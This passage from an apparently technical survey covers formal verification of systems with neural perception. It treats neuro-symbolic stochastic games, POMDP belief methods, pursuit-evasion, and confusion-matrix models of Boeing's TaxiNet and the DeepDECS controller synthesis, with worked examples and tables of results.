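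Yan and colleagues describe a second algorithm, policy iteration, which improves the two players' strategies in turn. It avoids solving a game in every region but must keep several divisions of the space at once, and they did not implement it. Their convergence proof guarantees, at best, that each full cycle reduces the error to √0.6 (about 0.77) of its previous value, compared with 0.6 per round for value iteration.

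### What the method assumes

The most questionable assumption, which the model of the two pilots shares, is full observability, meaning that strategies may depend on the whole global state. The percepts determine the available actions and the rewards, but the players choose as if they also knew both cars' exact positions. The red car's best strategy uses this knowledge. The car moves left in only one part of a cell, and the network's output is the same throughout the cell, so a car that knew only its percepts could not follow the strategy. No general algorithm existed for computing values without full observability. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption for one of the two players, and the next section covers its method.

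Perception must also be piecewise constant, with finitely many regions. A ReLU classifier meets this condition if a fixed rule breaks ties between scores. A network that estimates a distance in metres does not, because it has infinitely many possible outputs. Networks with smooth units such as sigmoids can have curved regions, which are hard to store and intersect. Rewards must be piecewise constant too. A reward equal to the distance between the cars would vary within every region, so no single number could represent the region's value.

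The environment's motion must be "invertible", which here means that every finite division of the space after a move must correspond to a finite division before it. Unlike in the usual sense, different states may still lead to the same one. For example, a car at height 3.3 that moves up arrives at 3.8, and a car already at 3.8 stays there because of the wall. The condition rules out motions that oscillate infinitely often in a small space, as sin(1/*x*) does near zero, because a single step of such a motion could require infinitely many regions. The proof that the game has a value also requires the motion to be bimeasurable, a technical condition on the kinds of sets that the motion maps to each other.

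Even when all the assumptions hold, a third car on the 8 × 8 grid would multiply the number of regions by 64.

### PRISM-games

PRISM-games is a model checker for stochastic games, and it extends PRISM, whose input language appeared in the corridor section. According to Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, its logic combines the probabilities of PCTL with the coalitions of ATL. For example, the formula

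⟨⟨red⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F≤8 parked]

means that the red car has a strategy that gets it parked within eight steps with probability at least 0.9, whatever the blue car does. This says more about parking than a discounted total does.

All variables in a PRISM-games model have finitely many values, so the model can't include network weights or continuous positions. It could represent the parking game on the regular grid if an analyst first divided the space separately, with two whole numbers from 0 to 7 for each car's position. Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the tool did not yet fully support neuro-symbolic games and that the experiments relied on prototypes built from parts of it.

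### When the other driver doesn't want a crash

Most drivers have their own goals, which partly overlap with those of other drivers, whereas a zero-sum game treats the blue car as an attacker that prefers crashing to parking. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by deviating from it alone.

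Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate both with three cars at an intersection. A car gets 5 points for driving through safely, −5 for yielding, and −100 or −1,000 for an accident. In the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the second car yields to the other two, for payoffs of 5, −5 and 5. With a signal that works like a traffic light, the second car can instead yield half the time and the other two can yield the other half. Each car then gets 0 on average, which is fairer but gives a lower total.

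In *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) compute such equilibria for a fixed number of steps. It is an open problem whether a Nash equilibrium always exists in concurrent stochastic games over unlimited time. Their method starts from one global state and builds the tree of everything that can happen, running the networks at each node. The networks can therefore be of any kind, as with COOL-MC, and the method needs no perception regions or MILP. However, the result covers only that starting state, whereas VENMAS covered a range of heights.

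The usual way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which works from the last step to the first. Yan and colleagues prove that when a node has several equilibria, picking the one with the highest total can turn out arbitrarily badly. In their example, a later node has one equilibrium that gives the two players 0 and 8, and another that gives them 5 and 2. Backward induction picks 0 and 8 because the total is higher. But the first player then has no reason to go to that node, and the game ends with 1 point for the first player and, say, −99 for the second. If backward induction had picked 5 and 2, the first player would have gone there, and the total would have been 7 instead of −98.

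Optimising the whole tree at once finds the best equilibrium exactly, but this nonlinear program grows exponentially with the number of steps. Yan and colleagues therefore propose "frozen subgame improvement". It starts with any equilibrium, selects one path through the tree, and optimises the decisions on that path while keeping all others fixed. It then repeats this with another path. The strategies remain an equilibrium throughout and the total never falls, but the search may stop before it reaches the best equilibrium.

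The test used a different parking model, a 5 × 4 grid with one-way rules and some forbidden cells. The percepts give the cars' exact cells, so the model contains no trained network. A car loses a point for each move, and in one version the slower car earns a bonus of 5.5 for a detour through a particular cell. With the bonus, frozen subgame improvement found a Nash equilibrium with a total of −4.5, while backward induction kept the routes that were best without the bonus. For correlated equilibria over six steps, backward induction produced a strategy in which the slower car collected the bonus and the faster one took the nearest spot. The slower car then ran out of time to reach the other spot, and the total was −2.5. The strategy from frozen subgame improvement parked both cars and had a higher total.

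### The two aircraft as a game

Yan and colleagues also turned the model with two VerticalCAS advisers into a game. The climb rates are now part of the environment, and each pilot's private state is a level of trust in the adviser, from 1 to 4. A pilot can choose either of the two accelerations that fit the advisory, or zero acceleration, which counts as ignoring the advisory. Trust usually rises after the pilot complies and falls otherwise, but with a small probability it stays the same.

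In one experiment, the pilots reach a safe vertical gap sooner when both try to maximise the gap at a given moment than when the intruder's pilot tries to minimise it. Yan and colleagues present this as an advantage of equilibria over zero-sum analysis. But since both pilots have the same reward here, the best equilibrium is their best joint plan, which can never do worse than one pilot working against the other. The comparison measures how much cooperation helps, and a guarantee based on the joint plan holds only if both pilots follow it.

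A second experiment adds rewards for trust and a cost for fuel. The aircraft start 50 feet apart vertically and moving apart, with two, three or four seconds until they lose their horizontal separation. These are the results when trust may fail to change with probability 0.1 for one pilot and 0.2 for the other:

| Seconds | States | Time to build the model (s) | Time to find a Nash equilibrium (s) | Gap reached (feet) |
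|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 82 |
| 3 | 3,174 | 4.4 | 1.5 | 123 |
| 4 | 36,639 | 1,497 | 26.7 | 199 |

Each extra second multiplies the number of states by about 12. Building the model soon takes far longer than solving it. If the building time rose by the same factor again, a five-second model would take about six days to build. Some of this growth comes from uncertainty about the trust levels. Without that uncertainty, the four-second model has 6,997 states and takes 37 seconds to build. With two seconds left, even cooperating pilots end up less than 100 feet apart.

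In the four-second runs, the pilots ignored a fifth of the advisories, or a quarter when trust always changed as expected. Yan and colleagues show one strategy in which a pilot stops accelerating at the third state, and they point to the lower fuel consumption. Their reward formula suggests a different reason. It has no fuel penalty while the gap is at most 200 feet, and beyond 200 feet the rewards for altitude and trust drop to zero. The pilots therefore do best by staying just below that limit, and they reach a gap of 199 feet.

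## A driver and a pursuer who know only what they perceive

In the parking game, the red car's best strategy depended on its exact position within a cell, which its percepts did not reveal. A strategy the car can follow must choose the same action whenever the percepts, private states and actions so far have been the same. These histories get longer at every step, so planners condense them into a belief, a probability distribution over the states the agent may be in. For a single agent with discounted rewards, the best strategy can choose each action from the current belief alone.

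Beliefs are harder to handle than states. If a car can be in one of two places, a belief about its location is a probability between 0 and 1, so even two states give infinitely many beliefs. With 16 possible cells, a belief consists of 15 independent numbers, and with continuous positions, it is a function over the whole area.

### A belief update by hand

In an invented example, a self-driving car looks for a parking space along a kerb ten metres long. Its network outputs "gap" between 6 and 9 metres, where the space is, and between 2 and 3 metres, where it misclassifies a driveway as a space. It outputs "clear" everywhere else, so two perception regions share the percept "gap" and three share "clear".

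At first the car may be anywhere along the kerb with equal probability. It then perceives "gap". The driveway is one metre long and the space three, so the belief is now 1/4 driveway and 3/4 space. The car drives forward one metre:

| Position before | Weight | Position after | Percept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m (driveway) | 1/4 | 3 to 4 m | clear |
| 6 to 8 m (space) | 1/2 | 7 to 9 m | gap |
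| 8 to 9 m (space) | 1/4 | 9 to 10 m | clear |

If the new percept is "gap", only the middle row fits, and the car is certainly in the space. If it is "clear", the other two rows fit equally well, and the car is at 3 to 4 or at 9 to 10 metres with probability 1/2 each. This is Bayes' rule, applied by removing the positions that don't fit the percept and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1.

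The belief becomes more complicated when the car's motion is random. If the wheels slip with probability 1/5, leaving the car where it was, a second "gap" no longer rules out the driveway. The belief then has three pieces, the last two of which overlap: 2 to 3 metres with weight 1/12, 6 to 9 metres with weight 1/4, and 7 to 9 metres with weight 2/3.

### The single-agent model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a Markov decision process in which the agent receives only an observation of each state. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) defines a neuro-symbolic version, built like the parking game but with a single agent and an environment that can also move by chance. The agent always knows its own private state and percept, so its belief only has to cover the environment states in which the network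 would output that percept.

Yan and colleagues store beliefs in two ways. A particle belief is a list of exact positions, each with a weight. It is easy to update but leaves out every other position. A region belief spreads each weight evenly over a polygon, as in the kerb example. Updating a region belief means moving, cutting and measuring polygons, and the motion must stretch all parts of a polygon equally, since otherwise the weight would not stay evenly spread.

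### Closing in on the value from both sides

Suppose that parking in the space is worth 100 points and blocking the driveway costs 200. The car can park only when it perceives "gap". It has two decisions, and anything it earns at the second counts only 0.8 times as much. The wheels don't slip. After the first "gap", it has three sensible plans:

| Plan | Worth in the driveway | Worth in the space | Worth at the current belief |
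|---|---|---|---|
| never park | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| park now | −200 | 100 | 25 |
| drive one metre, park if the percept is still "gap" | 0 | 53 | 40 |

The last column is an average with weights 1/4 and 3/4. The best plan found so far gives a lower bound, here 40, on the value of a belief, because an optimal plan can't do worse. The car does better if it gathers information first, although this delays parking and sometimes takes it past the space.

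The 53 is itself an average, because the third plan earns 80 points from the first two metres of the space and none from the last metre, where the car overshoots. We have to split the space at 8 metres to store the plan's value exactly, even though the percept is the same on both sides.

The upper bound relies on the value being convex: a mixture of two beliefs is never worth more than the same mixture of their values, because a car that learned which belief was right would do at least as well. A car that is certainly in the driveway can earn at most 0 in two decisions, and one that is certainly in the space at most 100, so the current belief is worth at most 75. Looking one step ahead gives a tighter bound. Parking now is worth 25. Driving on leads to "gap" with probability 1/2, where the value is at most 100, and otherwise to "clear", where the car can't park. Driving on is therefore worth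 at most 0.8 × 50 = 40, so the upper bound drops to 40 and equals the lower bound.

Because positions are continuous, no finite set of stored beliefs can be mixed to give every other belief. Yan and colleagues therefore add to the upper bound a term that grows with the distance between a belief and the closest mixture of stored beliefs.

Exact value iteration would keep every plan that might be best for some belief. In their basic parking model, with 5 actions and 32 combinations of private state and percept, one initial plan can become 5 after one round and 5³³, or about 10²³, after two. Heuristic search value iteration updates the bounds only at beliefs that matter for the starting belief:

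1. From the starting belief, take the action that looks best according to the upper bound.
2. Among the percepts that may follow, choose the one that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds, taking its probability into account.
3. Continue from the resulting belief until the gap there is small enough. The permitted gap grows with depth, since discounting shrinks its effect on the start.
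4. Update both bounds at every belief on this path, then begin again, until the gap at the starting belief is below the chosen accuracy.

Each update adds at most one plan. The computation stays finite because a plan's value is represented as a list of polygons with one number each. The network's perception regions provide the first list, and each update divides them further, as in the parking game. An update needs to divide only the regions that have weight in the current belief. It gives the others the worst possible value, which is a valid lower bound.

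The method needs discounting because the problem is undecidable without it, even with finitely many states. It therefore can't check an unbounded property such as "the car eventually parks with probability at least 0.99".

### Parking by belief

For their experiments, Yan and colleagues returned to the 4 × 4 parking square and trained a network with 14 hidden ReLU units to recognise its 16 cells. Its perception regions consist of 62 polygons. The car moves one unit per step and earns 1,000 points at every step at which it perceives itself in the cell of its parking spot, with a discount of 0.8. A larger version has 64 cells, four obstacles and a network with 15 hidden units. These are some of the results:

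| Square | Starting belief | Polygons in all stored plans | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, no obstacle | 3 particles | 80,494 | 2,389.3309 | 2,389.3333 | 33 |
| 4 × 4, no obstacle | 1 region | 36,467 | 2,047.9992 | 2,048.0000 | 99 |
| 4 × 4, one obstacle | 5 particles | 47,719 | 2,047.9990 | 2,048.0000 | 42 |
| 8 × 8, four obstacles | 3 particles | 1,410,799 | 343.5969 | 343.5974 | 1,820 |
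| 8 × 8, four obstacles | 1 region | 550,685 | 343.5964 | 343.5974 | 2,075 |

The target accuracy was 0.001. The first gap in the table is more than twice that, but this hardly matters for values in the thousands. A car that reaches its spot after *k* steps and stays there earns 5,000 × 0.8ᵏ points, so we can convert the values into driving times. A value of 2,048 means four steps, and 343.6 means twelve. The first row is an average over three starting positions, two of them three steps away and the other four steps away.

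The penalty for hitting the obstacle determined whether the strategy was safe. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the computed strategy moved the car up from all three starting positions and risked a collision, because later rewards made up for the risk. With a penalty of 5,000 points, every path avoided the obstacle. The first move was then "left", but from two of the three positions that would have taken the car outside the square, so it stayed where it was. A car that knew its position could have chosen a different first move from each starting position.

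Yan and colleagues also shifted the starting positions slightly after the computation, as an imprecise measurement might. The lower bounds from region beliefs were then always at least as high as those from particles. SARSOP, a fast solver for finite POMDPs, took less time on a model of all the states the car could reach in four or six moves. But for small shifts, SARSOP's lower bounds were never higher than those from particles, because the polygon method also updates the value of the area around each particle.

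The method worked less well on VerticalCAS, the collision adviser from the aircraft section. This version used nine networks of 16 hidden units, and only one aircraft was equipped with it. In eight runs of 2 to 40 minutes, the upper bound stayed at 0 and the lower bound ended between −1.24 and −0.07. Only one run reached the stated accuracy of 0.1. With a discount of 0.75 per second, the penalty of 1,000 for a near collision shrinks to about 4 points for a collision 19 seconds away, so a gap of 1 between the bounds is not negligible. The simulated paths avoided the other aircraft, sometimes narrowly.

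### Why the opponent sees everything

A second agent with its own limited perception would make beliefs much more complicated. A pursuer would need a belief about where the evader is. The evader's next move depends on what the evader believes about the pursuer, so the pursuer would also need a belief about that belief, and so on without end.

Yan and colleagues avoid this in their two-player model, a partially observable stochastic game, by giving the second player full information. That player knows the exact state, the first player's percept and every action taken so far, so it can work out the first player's belief. The analysis then needs to track only that one belief. The bounds work as before, except that each update requires solving a small game in which the informed player picks the most damaging action separately for each possible state.

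Assuming that the opponent has full information makes the result conservative. An evader that sees everything can do anything that one that sees less could do, so any total the pursuer can guarantee against the fully informed evader also holds against the other. But the pursuer may be able to do much better against a real evader, and a car may have no safe strategy in the model even though it would be safe among real pedestrians. The guarantee also assumes that the starting belief is correct.

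### A pedestrian who knows what the car perceives

In the first case study, a car approaches a pedestrian at a crossing. A ReLU network trained on PIE, a public video dataset, takes the pedestrian's last two positions relative to the car and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The car's private state is its speed, from 0 to 30 kilometres per hour in increments of 3. At each time step of about 0.3 seconds, the car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, while the pedestrian moves towards the road or back at 4.5 metres per second, a running pace.

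The network generally outputs "unlikely" when the pedestrian is standing still or moving away from the road. A fully informed pedestrian could therefore step back to trigger this percept and then run into the road. Few real pedestrians would do this, but a driving strategy that works even against this behavior doesn't depend on guessing what pedestrians intend.

In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, the pedestrian simply crossed the road. When the network recognised the pedestrian's intention early, the car avoided the crash. From another starting point, the network recognised it much later, and the solver found no strategy that was always safe. Stopping distance may also have contributed, because a car at 30 kilometres per hour needs 11.6 metres to stop at the model's maximum braking of 3 metres per second squared, and the model covers only the last 10 metres before the crossing.

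The solver reached its two-hour limit on all three pedestrian problems. The reported bounds don't match the stated rewards of −200 for a crash and 0 otherwise, but they would fit a scale on which every step without a crash earns 200. On that scale, with a discount of 0.7, a car that never crashes gets 666.67 points. For a single known starting position, the upper bound stayed at this maximum and the lower bound reached 620.54, a gap of 46. A crash four steps ahead would lower the total by at least 48 points, and one five steps ahead by at least 34. The strategy therefore guarantees that the pedestrian can't force a certain crash in the first four steps, a period of little more than a second.

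### A pursuer who never sees the evader

The second case study is a game on a 3 × 3 square. The pursuer can move one unit in any of eight directions and the evader in four. A network with 14 hidden ReLU units assigns the pursuer's position to one of nine cells, and the pursuer does not perceive the evader. The pursuer earns 100 points for each step when both are actually in the same cell, and the game continues after a capture. Yan and colleagues trained two such networks, one that matches the grid well and has 48 polygons and a coarser one that has 50.

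| Pursuers and network | Discount | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, accurate | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| one, accurate | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| one, accurate | 0.9 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 120 |
| two, accurate | 0.7 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 120 |
| one, coarse | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |

A single certain capture after eight steps would be worth 100 × 0.7⁸ = 5.8 points, which is between the bounds in the second row. The solver completed 169 iterations in the first 15 minutes but only 95 more in the next 105 minutes. By then it had stored 515 plans, up from 184, and every linear program had become larger.

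The run with the coarse network was the only one to finish before its time limit, because fewer regions were reachable. In the simulation, the pursuer misperceived which cell it was in, both at the start and after its first move. It cannot make moves that would leave the square from the cell it perceives, so these errors kept it out of parts of the square. The evader went to a corner that the pursuer would never visit and stayed there. Yan and colleagues conclude that the coarse network made the pursuer considerably worse. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the simulations, since the table has no run of the accurate network with a discount of 0.99.

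The players still need a way to choose moves using these bounds. A complete strategy would need an entry for every history, so *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024) computes each move during play, with one linear program per player and step. The pursuer can't see the evader's move, so it updates its belief as if all moves were equally likely. This always keeps the evader's true position in the belief, whereas assuming optimal play could exclude it if the evader did something else. The guarantee holds even if the pursuer's assumption is wrong, because the linear program also requires the pursuer to keep, for every position in the belief, the value guaranteed one step earlier.

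The evader tracks what the pursuer would believe if both played as computed. In the test game, this sometimes differed from what the pursuer actually believed. The evader's strategy still keeps the pursuer's expected total below the upper bound (6.07 in this game, with a lower bound of 5.07), but it doesn't take full advantage of the pursuer's mistakes.

### When both sides are partly informed

Yan and colleagues named games in which both players have limited perception as future work, starting with cases where all observations are public. Most recent research on such games deals with finitely many states and no neural networks. One common approach, used in the 2026 paper *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, replaces each player with a virtual player who knows only what both sides know. The virtual player picks a prescription, a table that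 assigns an action to every piece of private information the real player might have. This avoids nested beliefs, but a pursuer with eight moves and nine possible percepts has 8⁹, or about 134 million, prescriptions for a single step.

*ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues, 2025) turns the game into one whose state is a probability distribution over the hidden state and both players' complete histories. The paper proves that this preserves the game's value and equilibria, so point-based value iteration applies again. The bottleneck is the number of histories, since a pursuer with eight moves and nine percepts can have up to 72⁴, or about 27 million, after four steps.

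The tests included pursuit and evasion on grids of 2 × 2 and 3 × 3 cells, with a two-hour time limit. They measured exploitability, which is how far a strategy's guaranteed result falls short of the best possible guarantee. At three steps, the best of the three variants had an exploitability of 0 on every grid. At four steps, it had 1 on the 2 × 2 grid, and 6 and 0 on two versions of the 3 × 3 grid. Another variant reached 95 at four steps, and two older methods ran out of time or memory.

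*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) presents an algorithm that handles many more steps on some other benchmarks. It keeps one strategy per player and improves both only in situations that arise when the two play each other. It handled 100 steps in two games, with an exploitability of 0.03 for a value of 1.06 in one and 0.68 for a value of 4.9 in the other. The 2025 method ran out of time on both. The number of coordinates in the planning state still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the new tests did not include pursuit and evasion.

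## An aeroplane that taxis by camera: replacing the network with measured error rates

The networks of the parking cars and the pursuer received coordinates, which the model already contained, but it does not contain the images that a camera would supply. Boeing is developing an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aeroplane along the centre line of a taxiway. The camera takes a photograph, and a network called TaxiNet estimates from it the aeroplane's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses these two numbers to steer, the aeroplane moves, and the camera takes the next photograph.

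Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) checked this closed loop with PRISM in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. In the model, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is right or wrong.

### Why an exact encoding fails

TaxiNet has 24 layers, including five convolutional layers and three dense ones with 100, 50 and 10 units. Its input is a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, whereas a VerticalCAS network has four inputs. The dense layers use ELU units, which output *x* for positive inputs and e*ˣ* − 1 for negative ones. The exponential part is curved, so a MILP could only approximate it.

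Even with better solvers, a formula for the camera would still be missing. Since light, weather and sensor faults all change the picture, Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the camera as random. What the model needs is only this number, for every pair of a true state *s* and a percept *s*′:

α(*s*, *s*′) = the probability that the network outputs *s*′ for a photograph taken in state *s*

To estimate it, they needed labelled photographs and a way to run the network, but no knowledge of the camera or the weights.

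### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

TaxiNet outputs real numbers, so the researchers first sorted them into classes. Positions from 8 metres left to 8 metres right of the centre line form five classes, each 3.2 metres wide. Headings from 35 degrees left to 35 degrees right form three classes of about 23 degrees, called "left", "straight" and "right" below. Boeing specified the two failures to check. The aeroplane must not go more than 8 metres from the centre line, which would take it off the taxiway, or turn by more than 35 degrees, which would make it difficult to manoeuvre. In PCTL, the queries are P=? [F |position| > 8] and P=? [F |heading| > 35], where "=?" stands for the probability to be computed.

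Boeing also supplied 11,108 test images with known positions and headings. A confusion matrix counts, for each true class, how often the network reported each possible class. This is the one for headings:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

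Dividing each count by its row total gives the transition probabilities. For an aeroplane that is heading straight, the network reports "straight" with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. In PRISM, with 0 for straight, 1 for left and 2 for right, the row becomes one command:

```
[look] heading=0 -> 0.675:(seen'=0) + 0.304:(seen'=1) + 0.021:(seen'=2);
```

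The model keeps the true heading and the percept as separate variables. In each cycle, it samples the percepts for heading and position, the controller picks an action from the percepts alone, and the motion model updates the true state. The result is a Markov chain.

The network classifies the heading correctly in 70% of the images. Its average error is 7.9 degrees, so it often puts a heading near a class boundary into the neighbouring class. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that it makes no blatant mistakes, such as placing an aeroplane on the wrong side of the centre line. But the table includes 211 images in which the aeroplane was heading right and the network classified it as heading left.

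### Two control cycles by hand

A simplified controller shows how such mistakes lead to a failure. Suppose that it uses only the perceived heading. It turns right on "left", turns left on "right", and otherwise goes straight on. Each turn moves the true heading by one class. The confusion matrix then gives this Markov chain:

| True heading now | Next: straight | Next: left | Next: right | Next: beyond 35 degrees |
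|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.304 | 0 |
| left | 0.957 | 0.043 | 0 | 0 |
| right | 0.516 | 0 | 0.377 | 0.107 |

The aeroplane starts on the centre line, heading straight, and can fail within two cycles in only one way. The network first classifies the heading as left, so the controller turns the aeroplane right. The aeroplane is now heading right, but the network again classifies the heading as left, and the controller turns it further right. The probability of this failure is 0.304 × 0.107, or about 3.3%. The mirror-image failure never occurs in the model, because the network classified none of the 2,101 left headings as right.

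The controller in the study also uses the perceived position. The extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), contains the full PRISM code, which gives a probability of about 0.98% for a heading failure within two cycles. This is probably lower because an aeroplane that has wrongly turned right soon drifts to the right of the centre line, and its perceived position then makes the controller less likely to turn right again.

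The probability of failure depends strongly on how long the aeroplane taxis. In the simplified chain, it rises from 6.7% after three cycles to about 65% after 30. Without a time limit it is 1, because a failure remains possible from every heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient, since a separate planning layer sets waypoints and this system only steers from one to the next.

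The classes are coarse, like the corridor's cells. Headings of 12 and 34 degrees both count as "right", but the same small turn takes the aeroplane past the limit only from 34 degrees. The study's motion model is also simple and discrete. The study lists refining the classes and comparing the results with simulations as future work.

### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

Five positions and three headings make 15 true states and 15 percepts, so there are 225 combinations, not counting failures. Tracking the stage of the cycle and the number of steps multiplies this figure, but the model remains small. For 30 steps, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop to compute the probability that the aeroplane leaves the taxiway. A network with a thousand times as many weights would give a model of the same size, because only its error rates enter the model.

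Finer classes enlarge the model, but having too few images becomes a problem long before memory does. If all classes were half as wide, there would be 60 states and 60 percepts. A matrix for all pairs would have 3,600 entries, and the 11,108 images would average about three per entry.

### Rejecting doubtful photographs

A run-time check can keep some wrong percepts from reaching the controller. Păsăreanu and colleagues searched the three dense layers for patterns that go with position errors of more than 1 metre or heading errors of more than 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules combines eight conditions on the values of seven units. The system can test the rules while it runs the network, so the check adds little time.

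If a photograph matches a rule, the camera takes another one. After *M* rejections in a row, the system hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. Of the test images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed, so in the model each photograph passes with probability 0.821, whatever the aeroplane's true state. The model then draws the percepts from new confusion matrices, computed only from the images that passed.

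The network was more accurate on these images, and the failure probabilities fell. With the check, the full model's probability of a heading failure within two cycles is about 0.43%, less than half the earlier figure. Engineers can use this result to see how much an improvement in the network improves the aeroplane's safety.

The study found that the system rarely gives up. In the model, the probability of three rejections in a row is 0.179³, or 0.6% per cycle, and the probability of five is 0.02%. These figures assume that each photograph's chance of rejection is independent of the previous result. But if low sun or a dirty lens spoiled the first photograph, the second will probably be no better. The model also assumes that the aeroplane stays still while the camera tries again.

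### How certain are the error rates?

PRISM's answer is exact for the probabilities it is given, but these are estimated from a finite number of images. In the simplified chain, the first mistake occurred on 2,139 of 7,035 images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 29.3% to 31.5% for its rate. The second occurred on 211 of 1,972, which gives 9.3% to 12.1%. Multiplying the lower ends and the upper ends gives a range of 2.7% to 3.8% for the 3.3% figure. Both intervals contain their true rates with at least 90% confidence.

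For the full model, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a model checker that takes the counts themselves and computes a confidence interval for the property. At confidence levels from 95% to 99%, the intervals were narrower with the run-time check. But FACT could not go beyond four steps within two hours, and leaving the taxiway was the harder property to check. They judged that a newer method, designed to scale better, was not yet mature enough for their models.

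This is difficult because the error rates are now unknowns rather than numbers. Let *a* be the rate at which the network reports a straight heading as left, and *b* the rate at which it reports a right heading as left. In the simplified chain, the failure probability is *ab* after two cycles and *ab*(1 + *p* + *q*) after three, where *p* and *q* are the rates at which the network reports straight and right headings as straight. The full model has up to 26 such rates, and every further cycle adds more products of them.

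The intervals also leave out mistakes that never appeared in the data. FACT received only the transitions that had been observed, so it treated all others as impossible. Zero mistakes in 2,101 images are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.14%. In the simplified chain, allowing for that rate would add only 0.003 percentage points to the two-cycle result, but the omission would matter more if a single rare mistake could cause a failure.

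### What the model assumes about mistakes

More images would narrow the intervals, but images from sunny mornings would still give no valid rates for a wet evening. The analysis assumes that the mix of images stays the same over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates separate rates for each environmental condition, which is one of the remedies in the next section.

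The model also draws the position and heading percepts independently of each other. Păsăreanu and colleagues did this to keep the Markov chain simple, and they note that a joint matrix would be more precise. If rain blurs a photograph, both percepts are likely to be wrong at once, which separate matrices do not capture. A joint matrix would have 225 entries instead of 34, with an average of 49 images per entry.

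The model also assumes that mistakes in successive cycles are independent, given the true states. This is doubtful because consecutive photographs look much alike, and the model could therefore underestimate or overestimate the chance of failure. Suppose that strong glare on 10.7% of taxi runs makes the network report both straight and right headings as left for the whole run. On another 19.7% of runs, weaker glare affects only straight headings. The confusion matrix would still have rates of 30.4% and 10.7%, but the simplified controller would fail within two cycles on 10.7% of runs, three times the model's figure. After 30 cycles the share would still be 10.7%, far below the model's 65%, because only the runs with strong glare fail.

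Păsăreanu and colleagues describe their analysis as average-case rather than worst-case. Because the system was at an early stage, Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and it began retraining the network in response to the confusion matrices. That seems the right use of the numbers, because the finding that fewer misread headings make the aeroplane safer depends much less on the assumptions than a figure like 0.98% does.

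To get a guarantee without probabilities, one can work out which percepts would keep the aeroplane safe. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) first check the controller and the motion model with perfect perception, to find design errors unrelated to the network. They then search backwards from the failures to compute the weakest assumption, a finite automaton that accepts every sequence of percepts that keeps the system safe. For the simplified controller, the automaton forbids "left, left" from a straight start, and also "left, straight, left", but allows "left, right, left". It can run on board as a monitor. Nobody can prove that the network will always satisfy the assumption, so the confusion matrix is still useful for estimating how often the monitor would have to intervene.

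### DeepDECS: computing the controller as well

The taxiing aeroplane already had a controller. If the error rates are known before a controller is designed, an engineer can also use them to design one that relies on the network only as far as its accuracy justifies. DeepDECS, the earlier method from which the TaxiNet study took its model of perception, was developed for this purpose. *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method, and *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) reported an extended evaluation.

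The engineer first writes a Markov chain in which perception is perfect and the controller's decisions are unknown parameters. A program then adds the percepts, with probabilities from confusion matrices. Each combination of results from the run-time checks has its own matrix, so *n* checks lead to 2ⁿ matrices. The last step is a search for parameter values that satisfy the requirements, which are written in PCTL.

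In the first case study, a robot drives between waypoints and may meet another moving robot. At each waypoint, the other robot is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network with two output classes predicts whether they are. The robot then goes on, or waits and looks again. One run-time check accepts a prediction if the network's confidence, after a correction for overconfidence, is at least 0.8. These are the counts from 49,000 test samples:

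| True situation | Network's prediction | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| collision course | collision | 2,302 | 2,786 |
| collision course | clear | 180 | 353 |
| clear | collision | 1,266 | 8,447 |
| clear | clear | 25,095 | 8,571 |

On a collision course, the network therefore predicts "clear" and passes the check with probability 180 / 5,621, or 3.2%. (The worked example in the 2024 article has 7% here because it divides by the passed samples only. The article's own definition divides by all samples of the class, and only then do the probabilities add up to 1.)

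With the article's time costs, of which the main ones are 9.95 units for travelling on and 5 for each wait, we can compare three simple controllers by hand:

| Controller | Probability of a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| never waits | 20% | 10.5 |
| waits whenever the network predicts a collision | 2.8% | 12.3 |
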